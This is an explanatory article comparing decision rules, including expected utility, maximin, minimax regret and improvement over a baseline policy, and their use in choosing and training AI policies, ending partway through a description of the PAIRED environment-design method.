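# Decision rules anchored on a baseline in the design of AI systems

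## How the main decision rules differ

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options when the result of each depends on facts that the chooser does not know. The best-known rule, expected utility, weights the value of each possible result by its probability and selects the option with the highest average. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, normally follows the same pattern. The designer specifies a reward, and training searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it on average. Some designers instead want an AI system to do no worse than the system already running, to stay close to one that people trust, or to limit how far it can fall short of the best behaviour available. Each of these aims builds a point of comparison, or anchor, into the rule. Statisticians and economists have argued since about 1950 over whether a sensible chooser needs an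 anchor.

### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a state of the world (a way things might be that the chooser cannot control), and each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are a dry but encumbered walk, a wet walk, and a dry walk with free hands.

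A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the distances between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then averages 5 and leaving it averages 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, averaging 4.4 against 4. Theorists therefore need a way to measure the distances, and they use lotteries to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way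 from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

A prior is the probability distribution over the states that the chooser holds before seeing the evidence. Sometimes the chooser can base one on good statistics, but often the chooser can list the states and finds no distribution over them believable. Economists call this ambiguity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on using uncertain science in public decisions, treats ambiguity as normal in policy-making and looks for rules that work tolerably well in every listed state.

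### Policies, returns and models

An AI agent usually makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The standard description of this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each situation, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, a probability distribution over starting situations, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current situation contains everything in the past that bears on the future.

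A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes policies as either deterministic, with one action per situation, or stochastic, with a probability for each action.

The return is the total reward that a policy earns, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the practical reason for it: an agent that collects rewards forever could otherwise have an infinite return, and infinite returns are useless for comparing policies. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

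In reinforcement learning, "state" usually means the situation the agent is in, which the agent can normally observe. A state in a decision table is a column, and for an AI agent each column is a whole model of the environment, with one full set of transition probabilities. The agent does not know which model is true. To get from one setting to the other, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate the transition probabilities from past data, bound the possible error for each situation and action, and gather every model within those bounds into an uncertainty set. The rows of the table are policies, the columns are the models in the set, and each cell holds the average return a policy would earn if that model were true. Any rule for choosing between umbrellas can then be used to choose between policies.

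### Four rules

Write $u(a,s)$ for the utility of option $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s)$ for the prior probability of that state. Expected utility picks the option with the highest weighted average:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Maximin needs no probabilities. It finds the worst cell in each row and picks the row whose worst cell is best:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

The statistician Abraham Wald made this rule a centrepiece of his theory of statistical decisions. Leonard Savage proposed the main rival in 1951, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). That rival is minimax regret. The regret of an option in a state is the gap between its utility and the utility of the best option in the same state, and the rule makes the largest such gap as small as possible:

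$$\min_a \max_s \Big[\max_{a'} u(a',s) - u(a,s)\Big]$$

The name "regret" is a little misleading. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, preferred "loss" because "regret" sounded emotional and suggested that the chooser would eventually find out which option had been better. Some economists do mean the emotion, but in the design of an AI system, regret is only the result of a subtraction.

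The fourth rule compares each option with a fixed baseline $b$ and picks the one with the greatest guaranteed improvement, meaning the largest gain that holds up in every state:

$$\max_a \min_s \big[u(a,s) - u(b,s)\big]$$

Petrik and colleagues use this rule to choose between policies, with the policy now in use as the baseline. They call the quantity "robust baseline regret", which is an unhelpful name because the quantity does not involve the best achievable policy.

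### One table, four choices

Suppose a warehouse orders its stock by policy B and has four candidate replacements, A, C, D and E. In the first state, which has probability 0.7, demand stays steady. In the second, a supplier fails. The manager must pick one policy and cannot choose between policies at random.

| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility | Worst utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
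| A | 24 | 0 | 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 0 = **16.8** | 0 |
| D | 18 | 3 | 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 3 = 13.5 | 3 |
| E | 14 | 5 | 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.3 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.0 | **8** |
| B (baseline) | 12 | 4 | 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6 | 4 |

Expected utility picks A, and maximin picks C. The other two rules require a subtraction first. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) works through the procedure for regret, which subtracts every entry from the highest utility in its column, here 24 and 8. Guaranteed improvement instead subtracts B's utility in each column, here 12 and 4, from every entry in that column.

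| Option | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret | Gain over B in state 1 | Gain over B in state 2 | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 − 24 = 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 | 24 − 12 = 12 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |
| D | 24 − 18 = 6 | 8 − 3 = 5 | **6** | 18 − 12 = 6 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −1 |
| E | 24 − 14 = 10 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 10 | 14 − 12 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | **1** |
| C | 24 − 8 = 16 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 16 | 8 − 12 = −4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | −4 |
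| B | 24 − 12 = 12 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks D, whose largest regret is 6. Guaranteed improvement picks E, the only policy that beats B in both states.

Expected utility never ranks D or E alone in first place, whatever the prior. A has the highest average if the first state's probability is above 1/3, and C does if it is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, all four replacements tie at 8. So if a manager prefers D or E to both A and C, no unstated probability can explain the choice, and the manager must be using a rule other than expected utility.

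An anchor can change a choice only when the chooser looks at the worst state, or at the worst of several priors. Suppose the manager minimised average regret instead of the largest regret. The best utilities in the two columns average 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 8 = 19.2, so each option's average regret is 19.2 minus its expected utility, which gives 2.4 for A and 5.7 for D. The options therefore rank the same as they do by expected utility. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states the general result that, with a single prior, minimising average regret and maximising expected payoff are equivalent. Subtracting B's average of 9.6 from every row also leaves the ranking unchanged.

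A manager who randomised, picking A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, would average 13⅓ in the first state and 5⅓ in the second. That is a gain over B of 1⅓ in either state, which is more than E guarantees. Petrik and colleagues prove that randomising can make a much starker difference. In their example, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under another, one alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second alternative earns 2 and 2. Neither alternative improves on the baseline under both models, but a fair coin toss between them gains half a point under each. Mixing has no such advantage under expected utility, because the average of two options' expected utilities can never exceed the higher one.

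### The best option or a fixed baseline

Minimax regret and guaranteed improvement both subtract a reference point before taking the worst case, but the reference points are very different. Regret compares each policy with the best result available in each state, which is 24 in the first state (from A) and 8 in the second (from C). No single policy achieves both, so the manager will fall short in at least one state and can only limit by how much. Because the reference point depends on all the available policies, a policy's score depends on the alternatives to it, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes in a review of the classical rules. Deleting A, for instance, would change the choice from D to E.

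The baseline, B, is one of the options in the table. The manager can always keep it, which gives a smallest gain of zero, so a replacement has to beat B in every state. If E is removed, none of the other options does. D comes closest, gaining 6 over B if demand holds steady and losing 1 if the supplier fails, an average gain of 3.9 at the stated probabilities. Guaranteed improvement then selects B, while the other three rules still select A, C and D.

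Only the comparison with a fixed baseline favours the status quo because it is the status quo. Minimax regret gives B no advantage for being the policy in force, and B's largest regret of 12 is the second worst score in the table. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, since the fixed-baseline rule would keep C if C were the baseline.

Maximin often keeps the status quo in practice too. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that it typically does so regardless of the data. In a simple case from *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows the average welfare under the current policy but only a range for the new one, and the range extends below the current figure. Maximin then always keeps the current policy, while minimax regret adopts the new one whenever the midpoint of the range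 is above the current figure. But maximin keeps the current policy because its result is known and the alternative might be worse, and the same preference for safety leads it to choose C over B in the warehouse example.

Unlike the other three rules, maximin can also select a different policy because of something the choice of policy cannot affect. Suppose an insurer pays the warehouse 10 whenever the supplier fails, whichever policy is running. Every utility in the second column rises by 10. The regrets and the gains over B do not change, and every expected utility rises by 3, so the other three rules choose as before. Maximin now selects E instead of C, because the worst utilities are now 10 for A, 13 for D, 14 for E, 8 for C and 12 for B.

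The baseline rule must subtract the baseline's utility from the new policy's utility within each state. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with a common safety test that accepts a new policy only if its worst possible return is at least as high as the baseline's best possible return. E fails that test because its worst utility is 5 and B's best is 12, even though E beats B in every state. The test compares E when the supplier fails with B when demand holds steady. Even B fails when compared with itself. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also treat worst-case welfare and worst-case improvement as separate goals for a policy learned from imperfect data.

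People disagree about whether the anchor is a reason in its own right, a substitute for missing probabilities, or a bias. Petrik and colleagues treat it as a reason, because a hospital or an investor will not usually let an untested policy run without some guarantee measured against the current one. Savage, whose anchor was the best option in each state and not the status quo, defended minimax regret roughly as a substitute. He thought that when one's own probabilities are too vague to act on, a small and certain limit on the loss can settle the matter. By 1971, in the preface to the second edition of his book, he had put minimax rules on a list of "ill-founded" devices. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* criticizes the anchor as a bias in medical trials that keep the status-quo treatment unless a statistical test rejects it. By convention, such a trial allows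 a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the old treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly passing over a better one, regardless of how much patients lose by either mistake. If a trustworthy prior becomes available, someone who regards the anchor as a reason will keep it, someone who was using it as a substitute can drop it, and a critic who regards it as a bias will say that it should never have been there.

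## The case for expected utility without an anchor

Defenders of plain expected utility agree that the current policy is often the best choice, but they reject giving it a special place in the rule. If it has a long record, or if replacing it would be expensive, those facts belong in the probabilities and utilities, where the chooser can weigh them against everything else. A further bonus for being the baseline would count them twice. The formal case rests on axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. Each seems hard to deny, and expected utility is the only rule that satisfies them all.

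### What the axioms forbid

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first well-known set of axioms for expected utility in 1944. Their axioms cover choices between gambles with known probabilities, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives a casino as the obvious setting. Textbooks now usually state four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it forbids |
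|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent | Having no answer |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z | Ranking options in a circle |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Treating any chance of Z, however tiny, as decisive |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise | Letting a prize that both gambles share affect the choice between them |

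Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as though maximising the average of some utility function.

Savage extended the result to cases without known probabilities, such as a horse race. His chooser starts with only preferences among the rows of a decision table. Savage kept completeness and transitivity but replaced independence with the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some states, the choice between them may depend only on the states where they differ. Under two further axioms, the ranking of prizes cannot depend on the state in which they arrive, and the judgement that one event is more likely than another cannot depend on the prize at stake. The remaining axioms are mostly technical. Anyone who obeys them all behaves as though they had a single prior and maximised expected utility under it. So a designer cannot justify a different rule just by saying that no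 prior is available, because consistent choices imply one.

People often break these axioms, and Savage did too. When the economist Maurice Allais presented him with some gambles in Paris, Savage gave inconsistent answers. He later changed his answers and kept the axioms. Jessica Hullman (2025) defends the theory similarly in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*. She treats it as a logic of consistent choice and a benchmark for measuring real decisions, so she does not see people's departures from it as an objection.

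### How a baseline breaks them

When the warehouse manager uses guaranteed improvement with policy B as the baseline, the rule ranks E above both A and C. The earlier lottery runs A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Independence implies that E is better than this lottery, because replacing E with A in a third of the cases makes matters worse, and replacing it with C in the other two thirds makes them worse again. But the lottery guarantees a larger gain over B than E does, so the rule violates independence by ranking the lottery above E.

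The rule also violates the sure-thing principle, under which a state where two options do equally well should not affect how they are ranked. Suppose a flood is a third possible state, and D and E do equally well in it. If both beat B by 2 in a flood, their smallest gains are still −1 for D and 1 for E, so E ranks higher. If both fall 3 short of B in a flood, both smallest gains are −3, so the rule ranks them equally. Under expected utility, the flood adds the same amount to both averages, so their order doesn't change.

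The problem in both examples comes from taking the worst case, not from subtracting B. A baseline that moves with the status quo causes a separate problem, because the rule then keeps whichever of B and C is in force, on the grounds that the other could do worse by 4. The manager's preference between the two therefore depends on which came first, whereas the axioms assume a single ranking. Minimax regret has a related fault, menu dependence. Theorists separately dispute whether a trader could exploit such inconsistencies with a "money pump", a series of trades that drains the chooser's money.

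An advocate of anchoring can reply that the lottery between A and C is a hedge, which makes sense for someone who does not know the odds. Much of the disagreement is about this point. If Savage is right, a consistent chooser always assigns odds, at least implicitly, and under those odds mixing A with C has no advantage.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. As evidence that the bias is common, it cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose their existing service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose their existing service and 5.8%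 chose the other group's.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. Their example is a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence, which many people expect to have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask these people whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so anyone who holds this view should explain why the present level is one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

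The double reversal test adds a story in which a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, which a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to clear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless someone acts. Hardly anyone would add poison to the water to prevent this. The outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy with no poison in the water, so that should be good too. The present level of intelligence and the default usually coincide, but the story separates them, since people act to protect the present level when the poison arrives and accept the default when it clears.

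### Replies on behalf of the status quo

Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can pass their reversal test. The disruption of switching may outweigh the benefits, which could justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. They also imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people at their current height, and extra height brings no obvious benefit, so leaving height alone is reasonable. However, they think opponents of enhancement exaggerate such disruption, because a transition happens once and the benefits are permanent.

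Another argument for keeping the present arrangement is that it has adapted to its conditions. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best value, because evolution would have weeded out worse ones. Bostrom and Ord list four limits to this argument: conditions may have changed, old trade-offs may have disappeared, evolution may never have found the best value, and evolution selects for reproduction rather than a good life.

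The reply is stronger for a trained AI policy than for human intelligence. Training searches for settings that small changes do not improve, so it is not surprising if the policy is at a local optimum. But the reply has the same limits in both cases. The policy may now face conditions it did not meet in training, and the reward it learned from may differ from what its designers want.

The most ambitious reply comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this principle to defend some status quo preferences as fully rational. In his example, Job's children die and he later receives ten more, but he still has reason to regret the exchange. Nebel thinks the principle also gives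 opponents of enhancement a reason to resist, because a change in either direction might damage existing ways of life, though other reasons may outweigh it.

This defence covers valuable things, not the status quo as such. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost or danger to anyone. Driving on the left does not seem worth keeping just because it is the current practice. Most software policies are probably more like the traffic rule than like Job's children, though a practice that people have built around a system might deserve protection. Philosophers also disagree about why existing things deserve protection. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations, and *Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers one that does not appeal to status quo bias.

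A defender of expected utility can accept much of this. Nebel argues that preserving a valuable thing can make the outcome better. If so, the utilities of options that destroy it can include that loss, and the decision rule doesn't need to change.

### Caution without an anchor

Soares, in *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that caution belongs in the utilities. He compares a sure $100 with a gamble that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on 1, and costs him $898 if it does. The gamble averages a tenth of a cent more than $100, but he would refuse it because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollars help. If the same numbers were utilities, with the hurt already counted, he would accept.

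Soares also argues that worst-case rules do not provide the caution people want from them. Suppose there are two boxes, each with drawers A and B, and you do not know which box you have. Drawer A is a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 99% and otherwise pays enough to bring the average gain to $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B pays a sure $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Maximin over the averages picks drawer A, because 3 is more than 2, and the player almost always loses $1,000. Soares directs the example at maximin, but a rule of guaranteed improvement over not playing also picks drawer A. Both rules account for uncertainty about the box but not for the risk within each box. Expected utility with even odds on the boxes picks drawer B, even if dollars count as utilities.

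Switching costs are the simplest source of caution. In the warehouse example, A averages 7.2 more than B, so any switching cost above 7.2 is enough to keep B. When the gain recurs, the switching cost must exceed the discounted total of the gains. At a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that earns 1 more at every step gains 10 in total, so only a switching cost above 10 blocks it.

The value of waiting can matter much more. Suppose a new policy will turn out to be worth either 10 more than the current one or 8 less, and the switch can't be undone. If the designer must choose now or never, switching is worthwhile when 10p − 8(1 − p) is positive, where p is the probability of success, so p must be above 44%. Now suppose a pilot lasting one step would show whether the new policy is better. The designer could then wait and switch only if it is, which is worth 0.9 × 10p = 9p today with a discount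 factor of 0.9 per step. Switching at once is better only if 18p − 8 exceeds 9p, so p must be above 89%. The option to wait doubles the required probability of success, even though the rule has no anchor. This effect disappears if the switch can be reversed without loss or if waiting provides no information.

Estimation errors give the baseline another advantage. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So its overestimate is at least as large as the truly best option's, which is zero on average.

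Suppose a designer can keep a baseline that long experience shows is worth 0.5, or switch to one of ten new policies that are each truly worth 0. The designer tests each new policy, and each test has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, and at least one estimate exceeds 0.5 in about 97.5% of cases. A designer who treats the estimates as the true values therefore nearly always switches, and loses 0.5 with every switch.

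Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the designer's prior for a new policy's worth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, a policy with the score $V$ should be expected to be worth

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}\,V$$

With τ = 0.5, the winning score of 1.54 shrinks to 0.31 and the designer keeps the baseline. With τ = 1, it shrinks only to 0.77, and the designer still makes the mistake. The break-even value is about 0.69, so shrinkage protects the designer only if they don't expect too much variety among the new policies. The scores provide some evidence about τ. If they spread no more widely than test error alone would spread them, τ is probably small. Statisticians use a hierarchical model to estimate τ from the scores. Smith and Winkler used one, and there was another in a separate paper a year later, as one of its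 authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can also change the ranking. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One had a nearly exact label of 50. The other nine had labels that could be wrong by almost 20, and the highest read 60, but each of those boxes held 45 coins. A policy that has been used for years is like the box labeled 50. It wins because people have measured it better, and a new policy measured equally well would get the same credit.

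These corrections also work in practice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a method of this kind in simulations and at Meta. The method removed more bias than existing methods and gave more reliable error ranges, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

### Which rules survive selection

Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, judged decision rules by their results instead of their axioms. They simulated four rules competing over 10,000 random games per run, with ten runs for each combination of settings. Each game had 2 to 15 actions and whole-number payoffs from 0 up to 50 or 100. Every rule received the same random set of two, three or seven priors about the opponent's action. The expected-utility rule weighted these priors equally and maximised the average payoff. The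 maximin rule chose the action whose lowest average payoff across the priors was highest. The other two rules minimised the highest regret across the priors. "Linear" regret compares an action with the best action in each state and then averages the differences, while "nonlinear" regret compares it with the action that has the best average payoff under each prior. A rule's average payoff counted as its evolutionary fitness.

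With five or more actions and at least three priors, expected utility beat every other rule in all ten runs of almost every setting. With two actions, linear regret came first in 57 of 60 runs, though seldom by a statistically significant margin. The differences in payoff could be small. In one run with three actions and seven priors, the average payoffs against an expected-utility opponent were 32.29 for expected utility, 32.27 for linear regret, 32.15 for nonlinear regret and 31.77 for maximin.

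Galeazzi and Galeazzi also simulated choices without an opponent, which are closer to a designer's choice of policy. The program drew the true probabilities of the states at random. When those probabilities lay within the range spanned by the priors, expected utility had the highest average payoff in every setting but one, where it tied with nonlinear regret. When they lay outside that range, the results resembled those from the games, and linear regret again did well when there were few actions. The results did not convincingly support maximin in either case.

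The simulations favour expected utility in two ways. They score rules by average payoff, which expected utility is designed to maximise, and they draw the priors and the truth from the same uniform distribution, so equal weighting is a sensible guess. They also do not include a rule anchored on a baseline. The results are evidence that discarding a reasonable prior lowers average payoff, and that nonlinear regret is a better fallback than maximin when the truth lies within the range considered.

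### Small worlds

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse by asking where the probability distributions come from. Binmore raises the same question about Bayesian decision theory as a whole, and cites Savage in support. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, meaning a situation in which the chooser can examine every possible development in advance.

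As Binmore reads him, Savage expected choosers to arrive at a prior only after revising their beliefs. They first ask what they would believe after each possible course of events, find that these beliefs conflict, and adjust them until they are consistent. The prior summarises the result. In a large world nobody can finish this process, because some events will be ones nobody thought of. The axioms would then require consistency among opinions the chooser has never formed, and even consistent beliefs can be inaccurate. Binmore points out that physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain.

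One common approach is to give every state the same probability, but the answer then depends on how someone lists the states. If the warehouse manager lists "demand holds steady" and "the supplier fails", each gets 1/2, and A has the highest expected utility. If the manager splits the failure into fire, strike and bankruptcy, steady demand gets 1/4, and C has the highest expected utility, even though the world is the same.

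Binmore's argument is about decisions in general, but it also applies to AI. The people who deploy a new AI agent cannot list all the uses, users and attacks it will meet, and a prior over those conditions may reflect little more than the wording of their list. But Binmore does not object to a prior based on how well similar priors have worked in similar cases. A company that has replaced its recommendation system hundreds of times and recorded the results can defend a prior for the next replacement, while the designers of the first agent of its kind cannot. The argument does not clearly favour the anchored rules either. Guaranteed improvement needs no weights on the models in its uncertainty set, but somebody still has to list the models. Binmore doubts that a person who cannot settle on one prior will arrive at a well-defined set of them.

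## The case for minimising regret against the best possible policy

Anyone who trains an agent in simulation needs a prior over situations, and a believable one can be hard to find. A developer who wants a robot to pick objects from a warehouse bin must decide how the simulated objects will lie, but may not know how the real ones will. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed unsupervised environment design, in which the developer leaves such parameters open and a program sets them during training. In their version, the program looks for settings in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy, so training approximates minimax regret.

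A simulated world with all its parameters filled in is a level, and each level is a column of the decision table. The regret of policy π on level θ is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=U^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta})-U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

where $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ is the average return of π on that level and $\pi^*_{\theta}$ is the best policy for that level alone.

### Three ways to choose levels

In Dennis and colleagues' main experiments, an agent that sees only the nearby tiles of a grid has to find a goal. The open parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and the blocks between them. The agent earns 1 − 0.9M/T if it reaches the goal after M of the T steps allowed, and 0 if it never does. Suppose T is 250, and the agent can cross an open room but cannot yet solve a maze.

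| Level | Fastest solution | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Short maze | 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | **0.82** |
| Long maze | 200 steps | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Goal walled in | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest method, domain randomisation, sets the parameters at random. Training then maximises expected return under a fixed distribution that gives every level the same probability, because there is no reason to favour any of them. But randomly scattered blocks seldom form walls, so the agent rarely practises on a maze.

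A developer can instead train an adversary, a second program that builds levels to make the agent's return as low as possible, which corresponds to maximin. The agent's return is already 0 on three of the levels in the table, so the adversary does equally well whether or not it picks one the agent could learn to solve. Once the agent learns both mazes, only the level with the walled-in goal still returns 0, and the agent learns nothing by practising there.

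An adversary that maximises regret picks the short maze. It avoids the walled-in goal, where even the best policy earns 0, and ranks the short maze above the long one because faster solutions earn more. Once the agent masters the short maze, regret there drops to 0 and the long maze becomes the adversary's best choice. The levels therefore get harder as the agent improves, without anyone setting a schedule.

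Dennis and colleagues saw the same contrast with a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and the limit on its strength rose over 300 rounds of training from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. After that, the return-minimising adversary held the robot's reward at zero, while the regret-maximising one kept the task feasible.

### Total domination

Dennis and colleagues also prove that the correspondence between decision rules and ways of choosing levels extends beyond these three cases to every rule that respects total domination. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best return on any level. A rule respects total domination if it always ranks the dominated policy lower, and they know of no seriously considered rule that doesn't.

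Their theorem covers deterministic policies in a finite world. It allows each policy π its own distribution over levels, Λ(π), and ranks the policies by their average returns:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda(\pi)}\big[U^{\theta}(\pi)\big]$$

Some choice of Λ reproduces a given ranking if and only if the ranking respects total domination and treats policies as equal when they earn the same fixed amount on every level. The "only if" direction holds because any average of the dominating policy's returns is higher than any average of the dominated policy's. For the "if" direction, a suitable distribution can give a policy any average between its worst and best returns, so we can assign values one policy at a time, from the lowest-ranked upwards. Because the ranking respects total domination, there is always a value above those already assigned and below the best return of every policy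 still to come.

In the warehouse example, minimax regret ranks the policies D, A, E, B, C, from best to worst. C always earns 8, so its value must be 8. To match the ranking, the other values can be 9 for B, 10 for E, 11 for A and 12 for D. These are the policies' average earnings if the probability of steady demand is 0.63 for B, 0.56 for E, 0.46 for A and 0.60 for D. A manager who used a different probability for each policy, as here, would rank the policies exactly as minimax regret does.

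This makes sense as a training method, since a developer can train different policies on different levels. It is much less convincing as an account of belief, because the supplier's chance of failing does not depend on how the warehouse orders its stock.

Total domination is also a very weak condition, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. In the warehouse, policy E does not totally dominate B, for the same reason it failed the common safety test described earlier. A rule that preferred B to E would therefore pass, as would maximin, expected utility and guaranteed improvement. The theorem shows that any of these rules can be turned into a way of choosing levels, but it gives no reason to pick regret.

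### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues justify picking regret with a separate theorem about tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose the worst success earns g more than the best failure, returns within either class differ by less than g, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds on all of those levels.

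A policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has regret below g, because its return and the best possible return fall in the same class. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least g there, so its maximum regret is higher and minimax regret rules it out.

Maximin has no such property. If one policy earns 0 on both of two levels and another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second, maximin picks the one that never succeeds. Maximising expected return can also reject a policy that is certain to succeed. In Dennis and colleagues' example there are five levels, and a return of at least 75 counts as success. A steady policy earns 75 on every level. Five others each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each policy. Whatever the probabilities of the levels, the expected returns of these five average 80, so at least one of them beats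 the steady policy. Minimax regret picks the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

A defender of expected utility has a good answer to this. If success is what matters, the developer should score success as 1 and failure as 0. No policy then has a higher expected utility than the steady one, whatever the prior. If the original numbers are the true utilities, it is not obvious why the developer should prefer a certain 75 to an average of 80.

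The theorem is also fragile. If the agent may pick one of the five risky policies at random, it averages 80 on every level. Its largest regret is then 20, so minimax regret selects this random choice, even though it fails one time in five. The maze rewards do not meet the theorem's conditions, because a success can earn anything from 0.1 to nearly 1 while a failure earns 0. Crossing the open room in 200 steps instead of 25 adds 0.63 of regret, but failing on the long maze adds only 0.28. An agent that minimises its largest regret could therefore fail the long maze to avoid a delay in the open room.

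The argument is stronger for choosing which levels an imperfect agent should practise on. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and one random level in a thousand is a maze. An agent that fails on every maze loses only 0.001 of expected return, so training on random levels provides only a weak signal to correct it. Its largest regret is 1, on the mazes, so an adversary that picks levels to maximise regret would immediately choose mazes for it to practise on.

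### How PAIRED works

Nobody knows the best policy for a level that a program has just invented, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent to stand in for it. They named the method PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to keep, and the antagonist is the stand-in. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the mazes it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks on a 13 × 13 grid.
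2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The adversary and the antagonist earn the estimated regret, and the protagonist earns its negative.

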